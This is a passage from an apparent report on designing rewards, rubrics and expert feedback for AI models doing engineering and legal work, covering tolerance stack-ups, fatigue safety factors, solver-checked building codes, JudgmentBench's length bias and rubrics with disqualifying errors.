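This doesn't prove that the 190 parts were useless, because the study didn't ask engineers to judge them and the cutoff of 0.95 is arbitrary. IoU is also better than DrawScore at detecting a wheel whose opening has been filled in, because that error adds a lot of material but leaves the circles in the drawing almost unchanged.

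A metric that is better at finding errors may not be a much better reward. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with several metrics as the reward and tested it on 153 new parts.

| Reward | Valid parts | IoU | DrawScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.263 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.272 |
| Valid part or not (half as many steps) | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.199 |

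Training on DrawScore improved every metric over the starting point, but training on IoU produced more valid parts and a higher IoU, and its DrawScore was only 0.009 lower. Rewarding the model only for producing a valid solid made the shapes coarser. The researchers rescaled each part to match the reference before scoring it, because the model often got the size wrong. This makes sense early in training, when every attempt might otherwise score zero. But with rescaling, a bracket of the right shape at twice the size loses no points, so none of these rewards could teach the model to respect a tolerance.

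### Fit and assembly

Parts that are each within tolerance may still not fit together. Suppose three spacers, each 20.00 ± 0.10 mm thick, have to slide into a slot 60.20 ± 0.10 mm wide. At the stated sizes, the gap is 0.20 mm. Adding up the tolerances to find how far that gap can vary is called a tolerance stack-up.

The worst-case method assumes every part is at its least favourable limit. The tightest combination is a 60.10 mm slot with three 20.10 mm spacers, which gives a gap of −0.20 mm, so the last spacer won't go in. The loosest is a 60.30 mm slot with three 19.90 mm spacers, which leaves a 0.60 mm gap.

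The root-sum-square method assumes that some parts will be too large and others too small, so the errors partly cancel. It squares the four tolerances, adds them and takes the square root, which gives √(4 × 0.10²) = 0.20 mm. The gap is then 0.20 ± 0.20 mm, or 0.00 to 0.40 mm, so the spacers just fit.

That is valid only if the dimensions vary independently, centre on their stated values and roughly follow a bell curve. Even then, about 1 assembly in 740 will have a negative gap if ±0.10 mm covers three standard deviations of the workshop's output, or about 1 in 44 if it covers only two.

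The assumption most likely to fail is independence, because spacers from one batch tend to be off by the same amount. If the three spacers in each assembly are the same size, their errors add up instead of cancelling. The range widens to −0.12 to 0.52 mm, and about 1 assembly in 35 doesn't fit, even though nearly every part passes inspection.

A program can do both the worst-case and the statistical (root-sum-square) calculations, but the engineer responsible for the design has to choose between them, and needs measurements from the workshop that will make the parts. The worst-case method suits a one-off machine, a part that could injure someone if it jams, or a supplier with no measurements. The statistical method suits mass production, where throwing away one assembly in several hundred may cost less than tightening every tolerance. ASME Y14.5, the American standard for engineering drawings,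 has a symbol for statistical tolerances so that the workshop knows it must control its process. A reviewer shouldn't accept a design that passes only by the statistical method if nobody has data from the workshop.

Current models often fail at this stage. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models design the same small, gorilla-shaped 3D-printed robot and put each design through 23 automatic checks. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15 checks, GPT-5.6 Terra's passed 6, GPT-5.6 Sol's passed 5 and GPT-5.5's passed 4. Only Astra got the mounting holes right, and the other three designs had parts that ran through each other, such as a forearm and a rear leg.

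All four failed the checks on these points:

- **Fit:** whether mating parts still have clearance when every dimension is at its worst limit.
- **Fasteners:** whether each screw is long enough to grip, stops short of the bottom of its hole and has room for its head.
- **Tool access:** whether the parts can go in and a screwdriver can reach each screw straight on.
- **Assembly clearance:** whether any parts overlap in the finished robot.

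The researchers fixed the remaining faults in Astra's design by hand before they built it.

One design per model is too few to rank the models, and the verdicts depend on the tolerances the researchers assumed. For a 2 mm screw, their worst-case formula requires a hole wider than 2.85 mm. ISO 273, the international standard for clearance holes, gives 2.6 mm for even the loosest fit, so a design that followed the standard would fail. With the root-sum-square method and the same tolerances, the 2.6 mm hole passes by about 0.05 mm. Only someone who knows how accurate the printer is can decide which verdict is right.

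### Strength and stiffness

Stress is force divided by area, and engineers measure it in megapascals (MPa), or newtons per square millimetre. Anyone can calculate it by hand for a plain bar, but engineers use finite element analysis for complicated shapes. In this method, a program divides the shape into many small elements and solves the equations for all of them together. The results include the stress at each point, how far the part bends and the load at which it buckles.

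In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 50 design briefs and turned each into a list of requirements that a program can check. One brief asks for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. A program can check that the main tubes are 25.4 mm in diameter by measuring the CAD model, but it needs finite element analysis to check that the stress stays below 246.7 MPa, that the frame moves less than 25 mm near the driver's helmet, and that it could bear 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling. The brief supplies the loads.

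In 400 first attempts, models from OpenAI and Anthropic never met every requirement of a brief. GPT-5.5 achieved the best result, meeting all the requirements of 9 out of 50 briefs when it had up to ten attempts at each and received a report on its failures after every attempt. On average it met 60.5% of a brief's requirements, up from 38.8% in a run with two attempts. One of the largest gains came when the reports included how far each requirement was from passing and which load was responsible, instead of only "pass" or "fail".

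Three of the nine successful designs had first failed for clerical reasons. Their physics was mostly sound, but they lacked labels or mass figures that the checking program needed. Other designs had real faults that pictures didn't show. One spacecraft panel looked much the same before and after its repair, though its weight fell from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre. An engineer who saw only pictures would probably have missed the difference. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.5, but some of their faults will still not show in pictures.

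A part can also be too strong. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) asked four models to design aluminium parts with a factor of safety between 2 and 5 and as little material as possible. Depending on the model, 50 to 80% of the designs had a factor above 5 when the models had no finite element results, compared with 18 to 33% when they did. The test without those results covered only 27 designs, so its figures for single models are rough. The difference is clearer when the models are combined, with 6 of the 27 designs in the target range without the results and 49 of 83 with them. Even the designs that the system approved had average factors of 4.0 to 5.0, near the top of the range.

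Extra material costs money, and other parts have to carry its weight. In an earthquake, a heavier building also has to withstand larger forces. A reviewer who asks only whether a part is strong enough will approve every oversized design, and a reward that keeps rising with the factor of safety will train a model to make everything thicker. An engineer who writes a rubric therefore has to set a maximum factor of safety as well as a minimum.

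### Code compliance

Building codes set legal limits on a structure, such as how far each storey may sway in the wind. Once an engineer has established which code applies, comparing a computed value with its limit is simple, but computing the value is difficult.

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes the structure of a building and a physics engine simulates how it responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes. For each requirement, the engine returns a margin. If a value has to stay below a limit, the margin is (limit − value) / limit, so a sway of 8 mm against a limit of 10 mm gives 0.2. A negative margin means the design violates the building code. The system accepts a design only when no margin is negative. Otherwise it searches for a better column size, and if no size works, the language model chooses another change, such as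 adding a concrete core.

In one experiment, the researchers let a model grader decide whether to accept designs instead of the physics engine and kept everything else the same. The grader saw the brief, the code's limits and the design's dimensions, but no simulation results. It accepted designs in 49.44% of the runs, but simulation showed that only 20.56% of the runs had produced a compliant design. So 58.43% of the accepted designs (consistent with 52 out of 89) broke the code. With a stronger model as the grader, the figure was 56.94%. When the physics engine decided, 77.78% of the runs produced a compliant design.

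This is good evidence that developers should use a solver instead of a model grader for any limit that a solver can compute. The experiment didn't compare the physics engine with engineers, so it doesn't show that a human would beat the solver. An engineer with only the grader's information would also have had to guess how far a tower sways. The physics engine couldn't be wrong, because it also supplied the answer key. A model grader that could run the simulation might have done much better, because it would have had numbers to compare with the limits.

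The engine's results were reliable only for the requirements it checked. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, 91.28% of the answers passed the engine's checks. Only 35.64% also passed three further tests: an earthquake simulation, a wind simulation and a rule that a beam's open span must be at least four times its depth. Many designs broke that rule because the system tried thicker columns before any other change, which shortened the spans between them.

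The researchers then built the rule into the search. The share of answers that passed the engine's own checks fell to 61.54%, but the share that passed every check rose to 45.38%, and the designs used about 10% less concrete. An engineer who looked at a few of the early buildings might have noticed the thick columns immediately. Such a review is a good use of an expert's time because a program can then apply the missing rule to every later design. Jiang and colleagues warn that passing their tests doesn't make a building safe, and note that no licensed engineer has reviewed the designs.

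### The assumptions behind the numbers

In all of these studies, people chose the loads before the program ran. Li, He and colleagues assumed that their robot lands at 0.5 m/s and stops within 5 mm, which puts about 3.5 times its weight on its legs. If it stopped within 10 mm, the load would be 2.3 times its weight. The right figure can't be worked out from the robot's shape, because it depends on the floor and on how the owner treats the robot. Engineers may estimate such a load differently, and there are formal methods for pooling their estimates.

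The load path is the route a load takes through a structure to the ground. On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd at a dance and killed 114 people. One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods, and each rested on its own nuts. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and one from the upper walkway to the lower one.

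The total weight and the force in the rods at the roof stayed the same, but the nuts under the upper walkway now held up both walkways instead of one, so their load doubled. The structural engineers' firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, and nobody calculated the strength of the new connection. The National Bureau of Standards, which investigated the collapse, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength required by the city's building code, and the change roughly halved that strength.

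A program could have done this sum instantly, but only if someone had described the connection that the fabricator actually built. A simulation of the original drawings would have missed the change. A simplified model that joined each rod to its beam at a single point would also have missed it, because it would have given the right forces in the rods without checking the nuts.

The Hyatt case also shows the limits of approval as expert feedback. Qualified people received the drawings and stamped them as reviewed, but the stamp didn't record what they had calculated. A developer learns more from an engineer who writes down the force at each connection than from one who only ticks "approved".

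Models can set up some of these problems. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, gave 34 models written descriptions of mechanisms and compared the models' simulations with experts' versions, including which parts connect to which. For rigid parts, the best proprietary model succeeded 91.4% of the time and the best open one 86.0%. Parts that bend were much harder. The descriptions gave details such as masses, positions and connections, so the models mostly had to translate them into a simulation, whereas in practice someone first has to find the connections on a drawing.

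Extracting the load path from a drawing is harder still. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about large engineering drawings. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65%. In a sample of errors, 47.3% came from misunderstanding how things on the drawing relate to each other, as in the Hyatt error, and only 12.1% from misreading a detail. Difficulty making out the drawing explains some of the failures, since showing four models enlarged sections along with the whole drawing raised their average from 36% to 49%. But a developer who uses a model to extract the load path should still have an engineer check it.

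A part's failure mode is the way it is expected to break, and it determines which strength belongs in the factor of safety. Suppose a steel bracket starts to bend permanently at a stress of 250 MPa, its yield strength, and the highest stress in it is 100 MPa. Its factor of safety is 250 / 100 = 2.5. Berger and colleagues calculate the factor the same way, and the bracket would be well within their target.

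But if the load pushes and pulls in turn, the steel can crack from fatigue after many repetitions, at a stress far below its yield strength. Suppose the fatigue limit, the reversing stress that the steel can withstand indefinitely, is 80 MPa. The safety factor is then 80 / 100 = 0.8, and the bracket will eventually crack.

In an intermediate case, the load comes and goes but never reverses. A common formula, the Goodman rule, divides the varying part of the stress by the fatigue limit, divides the average stress by the tensile strength (the stress at which the steel breaks in a single pull), and adds the two results. The safety factor is 1 divided by that sum. With a tensile strength of 400 MPa, it is 1 / (50/80 + 50/400), or about 1.3.

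| Stress in the bracket | Factor of safety |
|---|---|
| Steady at 100 MPa | 2.5 |
| Rises from 0 to 100 MPa and falls back, many times | 1.3 |
| Swings between 100 MPa of pull and 100 MPa of push, many times | 0.8 |

The peak stress is the same in all three rows, so a finite element picture of it would look the same. An engineer has to say how the load varies and how often. If a worker will load the bracket only a few hundred times, 2.5 may be the right figure even if the stress reverses. The fatigue limit is also partly a judgement, because a value measured on polished samples is too high for a part with welds, scratches or rust. Aluminium has no clear fatigue limit, so the engineer must state how many load cycles the part has to survive. Berger and colleagues' tests use aluminium, but their benchmark covers only steady loads.

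Wear lowers the safety factor after the design has passed. If rust removes 1 mm from each face of a bracket 10 mm thick, the remaining 8 mm of steel has to carry the same load. The factor of 2.5 falls to 2.0 if the load pulls on the bracket and to 1.6 if the load bends it. A program can calculate this for any amount of rust, but the engineer has to estimate how much rust there will be and how often someone will inspect the part.

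The safety factor a part needs also depends on what happens if it breaks. Aircraft structures typically have a factor of 1.5 on the highest load expected in service, because extra weight burns more fuel, and manufacturers compensate with extensive testing and inspection. The ropes of passenger lifts usually have a factor of about 8 to 12. If a solver calculates a factor of 2.5, the part would be unnecessarily heavy in a wing but too weak as a lift rope.

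## Choosing the form of the judgement and writing the criteria

Once a developer knows which questions need an expert, they have to decide what form the expert's judgement should take. The expert can choose the better of two outputs, mark one output against a rubric, or correct an output in writing.

| Form | What it records | What it loses | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | Which output the expert prefers | The reason, the size of the difference, and whether either output is acceptable | Ranking outputs on qualities that are hard to define, such as persuasiveness |
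| Marks against a rubric | Which of the stated criteria the output meets | Anything the rubric's author didn't think of | Finding known kinds of error and explaining the result |
| Written correction | Where the error is and what should replace it | A score, and an easy way to compare experts | Discovering new kinds of error and producing examples of good work |

### Written corrections

A lawyer correcting the memo that relies on *Casey* would delete the undue burden test, insert the test from *Dobbs* and rewrite the conclusion. The edits show the developer where the memo went wrong and produce a better memo.

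Corrections are hard to aggregate, though. Two lawyers may fix the same sentence in different ways, and neither version shows how good the rest of the memo is. A sentence without edits may be correct, or the lawyer may have skimmed it. Lawyers also change wording they merely dislike, so the developer should ask them to label each edit as an error, an improvement or a matter of taste.

The reason for a correction can also be unclear. An engineer who reviews the bracket under a reversing load might change the strength figure from 250 to 80 MPa, which lowers the factor of safety from 2.5 to 0.8. Without a note saying that the load reverses, the developer can't tell when the lower strength applies.

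Corrections are most useful early in a project, when nobody knows which errors the model makes. If several lawyers correct the same kind of mistake, the developer can turn it into a criterion, much as the Vanguard team turned its experts' explanations into four criteria. The original and corrected versions also form a preference label, but training on that label rewards edits made for taste as well as those that fix errors.

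### Turning choices into scores

A choice takes an expert less effort than a correction, but a pile of choices isn't yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score θ and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

This is another form of the reward-model formula from the start of the report. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

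Suppose lawyers compare three memos, A, B and C. They prefer A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C in 12 of 20 (odds of 1.5 to 1). The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A scores ln 3 = 1.10 more than B, and B scores ln 1.5 = 0.41 more than C. Only the differences matter, so by convention the scores add up to zero, which gives 0.87 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.64 for C.

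The model can then predict a comparison that nobody has made. The odds of A beating C are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If lawyers compared A with C and chose A only 60% of the time, no three scores would fit all the results exactly. The mismatch might be due to chance, or the lawyers might prefer A to B for A's reasoning and C to A for C's brevity.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores can't show whether even the best memo is fit to send to a client. If all three memos relied on *Casey*, the lawyers could still rank them and put A first.

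### The JudgmentBench experiment

JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, compares choices with rubrics on the same legal work. Its 30 tasks, 16 on business deals and 14 on lawsuits, come from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. One task asks for a contract clause more favourable to the client, and another asks for counterarguments to a brief. Each task came with a rubric that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed.

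There is no independent measure of a memo's quality to test the two methods against, so the researchers created differences in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions differed only in how much they demanded of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so that one unusually good or bad document wouldn't decide the result. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

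Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the documents. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either chose the better document in each of the three pairs or scored each document with the rubric. The two methods alternated from task to task, and the lawyers couldn't declare a tie between two documents. The study collected 1,530 choices and 1,539 rubric scores.

| Result | Choices | Rubrics |
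|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "good" ranked above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if it swaps two neighbouring levels and −1 if it reverses the order. For each task, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements and calculated the correlation using Bradley-Terry scores for the choices and average marks for the rubrics.

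Pooling explains how choices can reach 0.908 when a single choice matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time. Each pair of levels in a task received 17 choices on average. If each choice independently had that chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A developer who collects only one or two opinions on each pair shouldn't expect a result close to 0.908.

More lawyers wouldn't necessarily have fixed the rubrics, because the criteria often didn't distinguish between documents from different levels. When the researchers compared such documents criterion by criterion, both got the same points about three quarters of the time. For example, a thin memo and a thoughtful one can earn the same mark on a criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline".

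The lawyers also took less than half as long to make a choice as to give a rubric score. But there are three reasons not to conclude that choices are simply better.

First, the researchers created the quality levels by prompting, and all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. They also tested documents with mixed qualities and found a similar gap between the methods, but GPT-5.4, not lawyers, judged those documents. The six qualities did not include whether the law was correct. The experiment therefore measures how well lawyers notice thinner work, and gives little evidence about which method would catch a memo that relies on an overruled case.

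Second, the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To separate length from quality, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The share of choices favouring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They then assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

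50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The model predicts that lawyers would have chosen the excellent document only 57% of the time if both had been equally long. The 66% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents.

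The third reason is that the most experienced lawyers matched the intended order least often. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, and those with 20 years or more only 55.7%. The groups are small (14 and 7 lawyers), and the senior lawyers may just have worked faster. But they may also have been less impressed by extra detail, in which case the intended order doesn't quite match the quality that clients pay for.

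A developer who collects choices should therefore pair documents of similar length where possible, and otherwise report how often the longer one won.

### What a rubric offers in return

Nagl, who reviewed methods of grading legal answers, defends rubrics because people can audit them. Anyone can check the standard, how the grader applied it to an answer, and how the marks led to the result. A choice between two memos does not record the grader's reasons. Such choices also rank a memo only against the others in the set, so its rank depends on which memos those are.

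Nagl also points out that nobody had tested JudgmentBench's rubrics on answers that experts had already graded. Real answers differ in the issues they cover, and coverage is what a rubric measures best. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics are still useful for identifying what is wrong with an output. They suggest that a rubric could guide a comparison instead of serving as an alternative to it.

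For legal memos and engineering designs, a developer should use a rubric before asking experts to make comparisons. The rubric can remove work with a known serious error, and experts can then compare what is left. If the experts only made comparisons, their overall preferences might not reveal an error such as reliance on an overruled case.

### Writing criteria that two experts would read the same way

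*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public example for law. It has 500 legal and 600 financial tasks with 19,356 criteria in all, written by 182 professionals. A legal task typically has 17 criteria. Everyone who contributed to the legal tasks has a law degree. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, and the project encouraged them to hint at the jurisdiction, because the correct answer often depends on it.

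The project's rules for criteria are easiest to see on a bad one, such as "discusses the relevant abortion cases accurately".

- **One point per criterion.** A memo may describe *Dobbs* correctly and *Casey* wrongly, and a single mark can't record both.
- **True or false.** Most readers should agree on whether the memo meets the criterion. Two lawyers could easily disagree about "accurately".
- **Self-contained.** The criterion should include everything the marker needs. A marker who doesn't know which cases are relevant can't apply this one.
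- **No overlap.** The rubric should cover everything that matters, but only once.

A better version would be "states that *Dobbs* (2022) overruled *Casey*", with a separate criterion for the test that courts apply now. The author shouldn't then add a penalty for "treats *Casey* as current law", because a memo with that mistake would lose points twice.

Each criterion also needs a weight. Akyürek and colleagues asked their experts to choose one of six levels of importance before assigning a numerical weight, which makes the weights more consistent.

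| Level | Weight | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | 4 to 7 | Adds substantial accuracy or depth |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | Useful but optional |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | An irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant mistake in an otherwise valid answer |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

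At the end, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid. This is good evidence that the individual criteria make sense, but it doesn't show that the rubric is complete or that an unacceptable answer would get a low total score.

### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

Binary criteria can unfairly mark down a good answer that takes an unexpected route. Nagl draws on German examination law, which deals with this problem in detail. German courts don't let examiners mark a defensible, consistently argued answer as wrong or penalize the same error twice.

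Suppose a client asks whether she can sue a builder over a leaking roof. The rubric gives 4 points for analysing whether the deadline for suing has passed and 6 for analysing whether the builder was negligent. A memo defensibly argues that the deadline has passed, so it doesn't analyse negligence. A score of 4 out of 10 would be too low for a sound answer, but removing the negligence points and scoring it 4 out of 4 would give full marks for less work.

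Nagl's solution is a separate set of criteria for the alternative route, weighted so that equally good work can earn an equal score. For the roof memo, the lawyer might give all 10 points to the deadline and expect a discussion of every exception that could extend it. It may be easier to prevent the problem by telling the model to analyse negligence even if the claim appears to be too late, as a careful lawyer would in case the court decides the claim is in time.

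If the memo misreads the statute and wrongly concludes that the deadline has passed, it loses the points for that step. The marker then judges the later steps as if that conclusion were correct, so the memo loses points for the misreading only once. If the memo makes a new mistake when it discusses negligence, that mistake counts separately.

Rubrics can allow for most alternative routes by awarding points for the argument instead of the conclusion. No rubric author will foresee every route, so the marking form needs options for "not applicable" and "unsure" as well as "met" and "not met". An expert should look at every answer marked "unsure" before it gets a score.

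### A legal rubric, and a memo that scores 92

The rubric below is for the memo on an abortion restriction under the federal Constitution. It follows these rules and totals 100 points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the question as whether the restriction is valid under the federal Constitution | 10 |
| Describes what the restriction prohibits and its exceptions | 12 |
| Every citation leads to the case it names | 10 |
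| Every quotation matches the opinion word for word | 10 |
| Does not present *Casey*, which *Dobbs* overruled in 2022, as current federal law | 8 |
| Applies the legal test it has stated to the terms of the restriction | 22 |
| Answers an argument against its conclusion | 16 |
| Reaches the conclusion that its own analysis supports | 12 |

Suppose the memo applies the undue burden test thoroughly and is careful in every other way. It loses 8 points for relying on *Casey*. It keeps the 22 points for applying its stated test and the 12 for a consistent conclusion, because any mistakes there follow from relying on *Casey*. It scores 92 out of 100, but a client who followed its advice could lose in court.

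The ban on double penalties is partly responsible, but it's still a good rule because without it the developer couldn't tell a memo with one mistake from a memo that reasons badly throughout. In examination law, the rule exists to be fair to candidates, but a client who gets bad advice doesn't care how many separate mistakes led to it.

Raising the weight doesn't solve the problem. If the pass mark is 70 out of 100, the *Casey* criterion must be worth more than 30 points to fail the memo by itself. Four criteria for errors this serious would take more than 120 points, leaving none for the quality of the analysis.

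*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness, despite its more elaborate weights. It contains 1,346 professional tasks, including 215 in law, with rubrics that experts revised from models' drafts. The experts label each criterion essential, important or optional and also give it a weight from 1 to 10. But the final score is only a weighted average. If a rubric has one essential criterion with a weight of 10 and 17 others with an average weight of 6, an answer that fails only the essential one still scores 91%.

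The solution is to keep disqualifying errors out of the sum. The author lists them before anyone starts marking, and an output with any of them fails whatever its score. For this memo, the list might be:

- It cites a case that doesn't exist.
- It relies on an overruled decision for a point that its conclusion depends on, without saying that a later court overruled it.
- It claims that a court decided something it did not, on a point that its conclusion depends on.

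The memo's result is now "fail: relies on an overruled decision", with a score of 92. The score is still worth keeping because it shows that the model needs to learn only one thing.

The list of disqualifying errors needs careful wording. Without "for a point that its conclusion depends on", a memo would fail for mentioning *Casey* in a paragraph on the history of abortion law. Without "without saying that a later court overruled it", a brief would fail for acknowledging that *Casey* was overruled and offering it to a state court as persuasive reasoning. The list should also be short. If every wrong page number is disqualifying, nearly every output will fail, and the verdict will no longer separate careless memos from dangerous ones.

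Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors are enough on their own to fail an answer, so they need to settle this before marking. An examiner who decides while marking can fail an answer for a reason they didn't apply to the previous one.

### What happened in the Polish examination

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber answer 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and then have two hours to write a judgment in a practical case. Karp and colleagues tuned their system on five past examinations (250 questions and five cases) and got satisfactory results. In the 2025 examination, all three models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions but failed the written part.

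The model grader had the examiners' criteria, but it gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examiners gave them 8 to 37. According to Nagl, the examiners failed all three for fundamental errors.

A list of disqualifying errors might have prevented this, but nobody tested that. The grader took only 10 to 15 points off each judgment, so it either missed the fundamental errors or gave them very little weight. A list can help a grader know what to look for, and it stops a high total from hiding an error that the grader has found, but somebody still has to recognize the error. A lawyer should therefore check for disqualifying errors at least until a model grader has been shown to find them.

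A weighted score is an average, but Karp and colleagues also observe that the law requires work to be "always correct" instead of "correct on average".

### Criteria for engineering work

*Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 tasks in civil, structural, electrical and mechanical engineering. Practising engineers wrote 44 of them from start to finish, with 941 binary criteria, about 21 per task. Each of the 44 comes with the kind of project folder an engineer inherits on joining a job, including drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated versions.

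In one task, the model has to check a cost estimate against three drainage drawings and a hydraulic report, correct the quantities and prices, and write a memo. One criterion, with a weight of 10, requires the memo to give the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70. Some presentation criteria have a weight of only 1. The subtotal criterion is easy to apply because an engineer has already done the hard part, which is working out the exact figure.

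An exact figure doesn't suit a design task, because many designs can be right. The next rubric is for a steel bracket under a load that alternately pushes and pulls. The brief requires a factor of safety from 1.5 to 3.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Every hole centre is within 0.2 mm of its stated position | 15 |
| Describes the load as reversing, not steady | 15 |
| Names fatigue as the failure mode that governs the design | 15 |
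| Uses a strength value that fits the failure mode it has named | 15 |
| Calculates the stress correctly from its stated load and dimensions | 20 |
| Divides strength by stress correctly to get the factor of safety | 10 |
| Reports a factor of safety no higher than 3 | 10 |

Suppose the model describes the load correctly but treats the bracket as if it could fail only by bending permanently. It divides the yield strength of 250 MPa by a stress of 100 MPa and reports a factor of 2.5. It fails only the third criterion. The yield strength fits the failure mode the model named, and the arithmetic is correct, so the design scores 85.

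With a fatigue limit of 80 MPa, the actual factor is 0.8, and the bracket will eventually crack. The rubric therefore needs a disqualifying error: "the factor of safety against fatigue, calculated independently with the engineer's strength value, is below 1.5". A program can do that calculation for every design once the engineer has chosen the failure mode and the strength. Unlike the points, this check does not depend on how the model reached its answer, because one mistake can be enough to make a bracket crack.

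The criteria don't prescribe a shape, so the model can use ribs, thicker steel or a different layout. An aluminium bracket could also earn full marks if the brief allows it and the engineer supplies a fatigue strength for the number of load cycles the bracket must survive.

Han and colleagues use a similar method for most of the other 41 tasks, which engineers and AI agents built together. Their concern was that a pass-or-fail rubric can't distinguish a good design from one that is merely allowed. Two wiring plans can both meet every rule while one costs over 20% more to install. On 37 of these tasks, they use the formula

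s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′,

where p is the share of requirements that the design meets. O′ measures how good the design is, usually in terms of cost, from 0 for a basic compliant design to 1 for the best theoretically possible. G is 1 if the design meets every "hard" requirement, meaning those on safety and feasibility, and 0 if it misses even one.

Suppose a design meets 29 of 30 requirements and has an O′ of 0.5. If the missed requirement is a documentation rule, the design scores 0.4 × 0.967 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.69. If it is a safety rule, the second term becomes zero and the design scores 0.39.

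The best system tested, Claude Opus 5.5 running in the Claude Code software, met 91% of the requirements on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard requirement. A developer who saw only the first figure would think the designs were nearly finished.

The formula still gives an unsafe design up to 40% of the marks. This may be useful for measuring progress, but it doesn't show whether the design should be built. Two other tasks, which ask for the routes of pipes and cables through a building, give a design 0 if two parts collide or a row of equipment has no supply. In the two site-planning tasks, an infeasible plan can get up to 50%. Whatever the partial score, the developer should record the failure separately, so that nobody mistakes 39% for a weak but usable design.

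### Testing the rubric before using it

Rubric authors can find many of these faults by testing the rubric on prepared examples before an expert marks any real outputs. For the legal rubric, they could prepare a sound memo and another that takes a defensible alternative route, both of which should pass. They could also make two altered copies of the sound memo. The copy that relies on *Casey* should fail, and the copy with three pages of padding shouldn't score higher than the original. For the bracket, the test set should include the design with a safety factor of 0.8 and one so thick that its factor is 6. The thick design would lose only 10 points under the rubric above, so the authors have to decide whether excess weight should also disqualify a design.

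Some faults in the rubric will appear only during marking, for example when a model finds a sound solution that nobody expected. Nagl recommends writing a new version of the rubric, documenting the change and re-marking every earlier output on the changed criteria. Otherwise, two identical memos could receive different scores because one was marked before the change and the other after it.

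## Finding qualified experts and budgeting their time

A law degree or an engineering licence doesn't qualify a person to apply the criteria to every item, so a developer should write down what each item requires before recruiting anyone.

| | A memo on a police search of a car in New Jersey | The foundations of a small office building in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Admission to the New Jersey bar | A professional engineer's licence |
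| Specialty | Criminal law | Geotechnical or structural engineering |
| Jurisdiction or design code | Search law under the federal and New Jersey constitutions | Ohio's building code and the edition of the load standard it uses |
| Recent practice | Search cases in the last few years | Foundations designed under that edition |

Suppose the memo says that police who arrest a driver may search the inside of the car, and cites *New York v. Belton* (1981). A corporate lawyer who remembers *Belton* from law school can see that the opinion supports the claim and approve the citation. But in *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), the Supreme Court limited these searches to cases where the arrested person can still reach into the car or the police have reason to believe it contains evidence of the crime that led to the arrest. The Court presented this as a narrower reading of *Belton*, so a search for the word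 "overruled" may miss the change. New Jersey's supreme court had already rejected *Belton*'s rule under the state constitution in 2006. A criminal lawyer in New Jersey would probably know both decisions.

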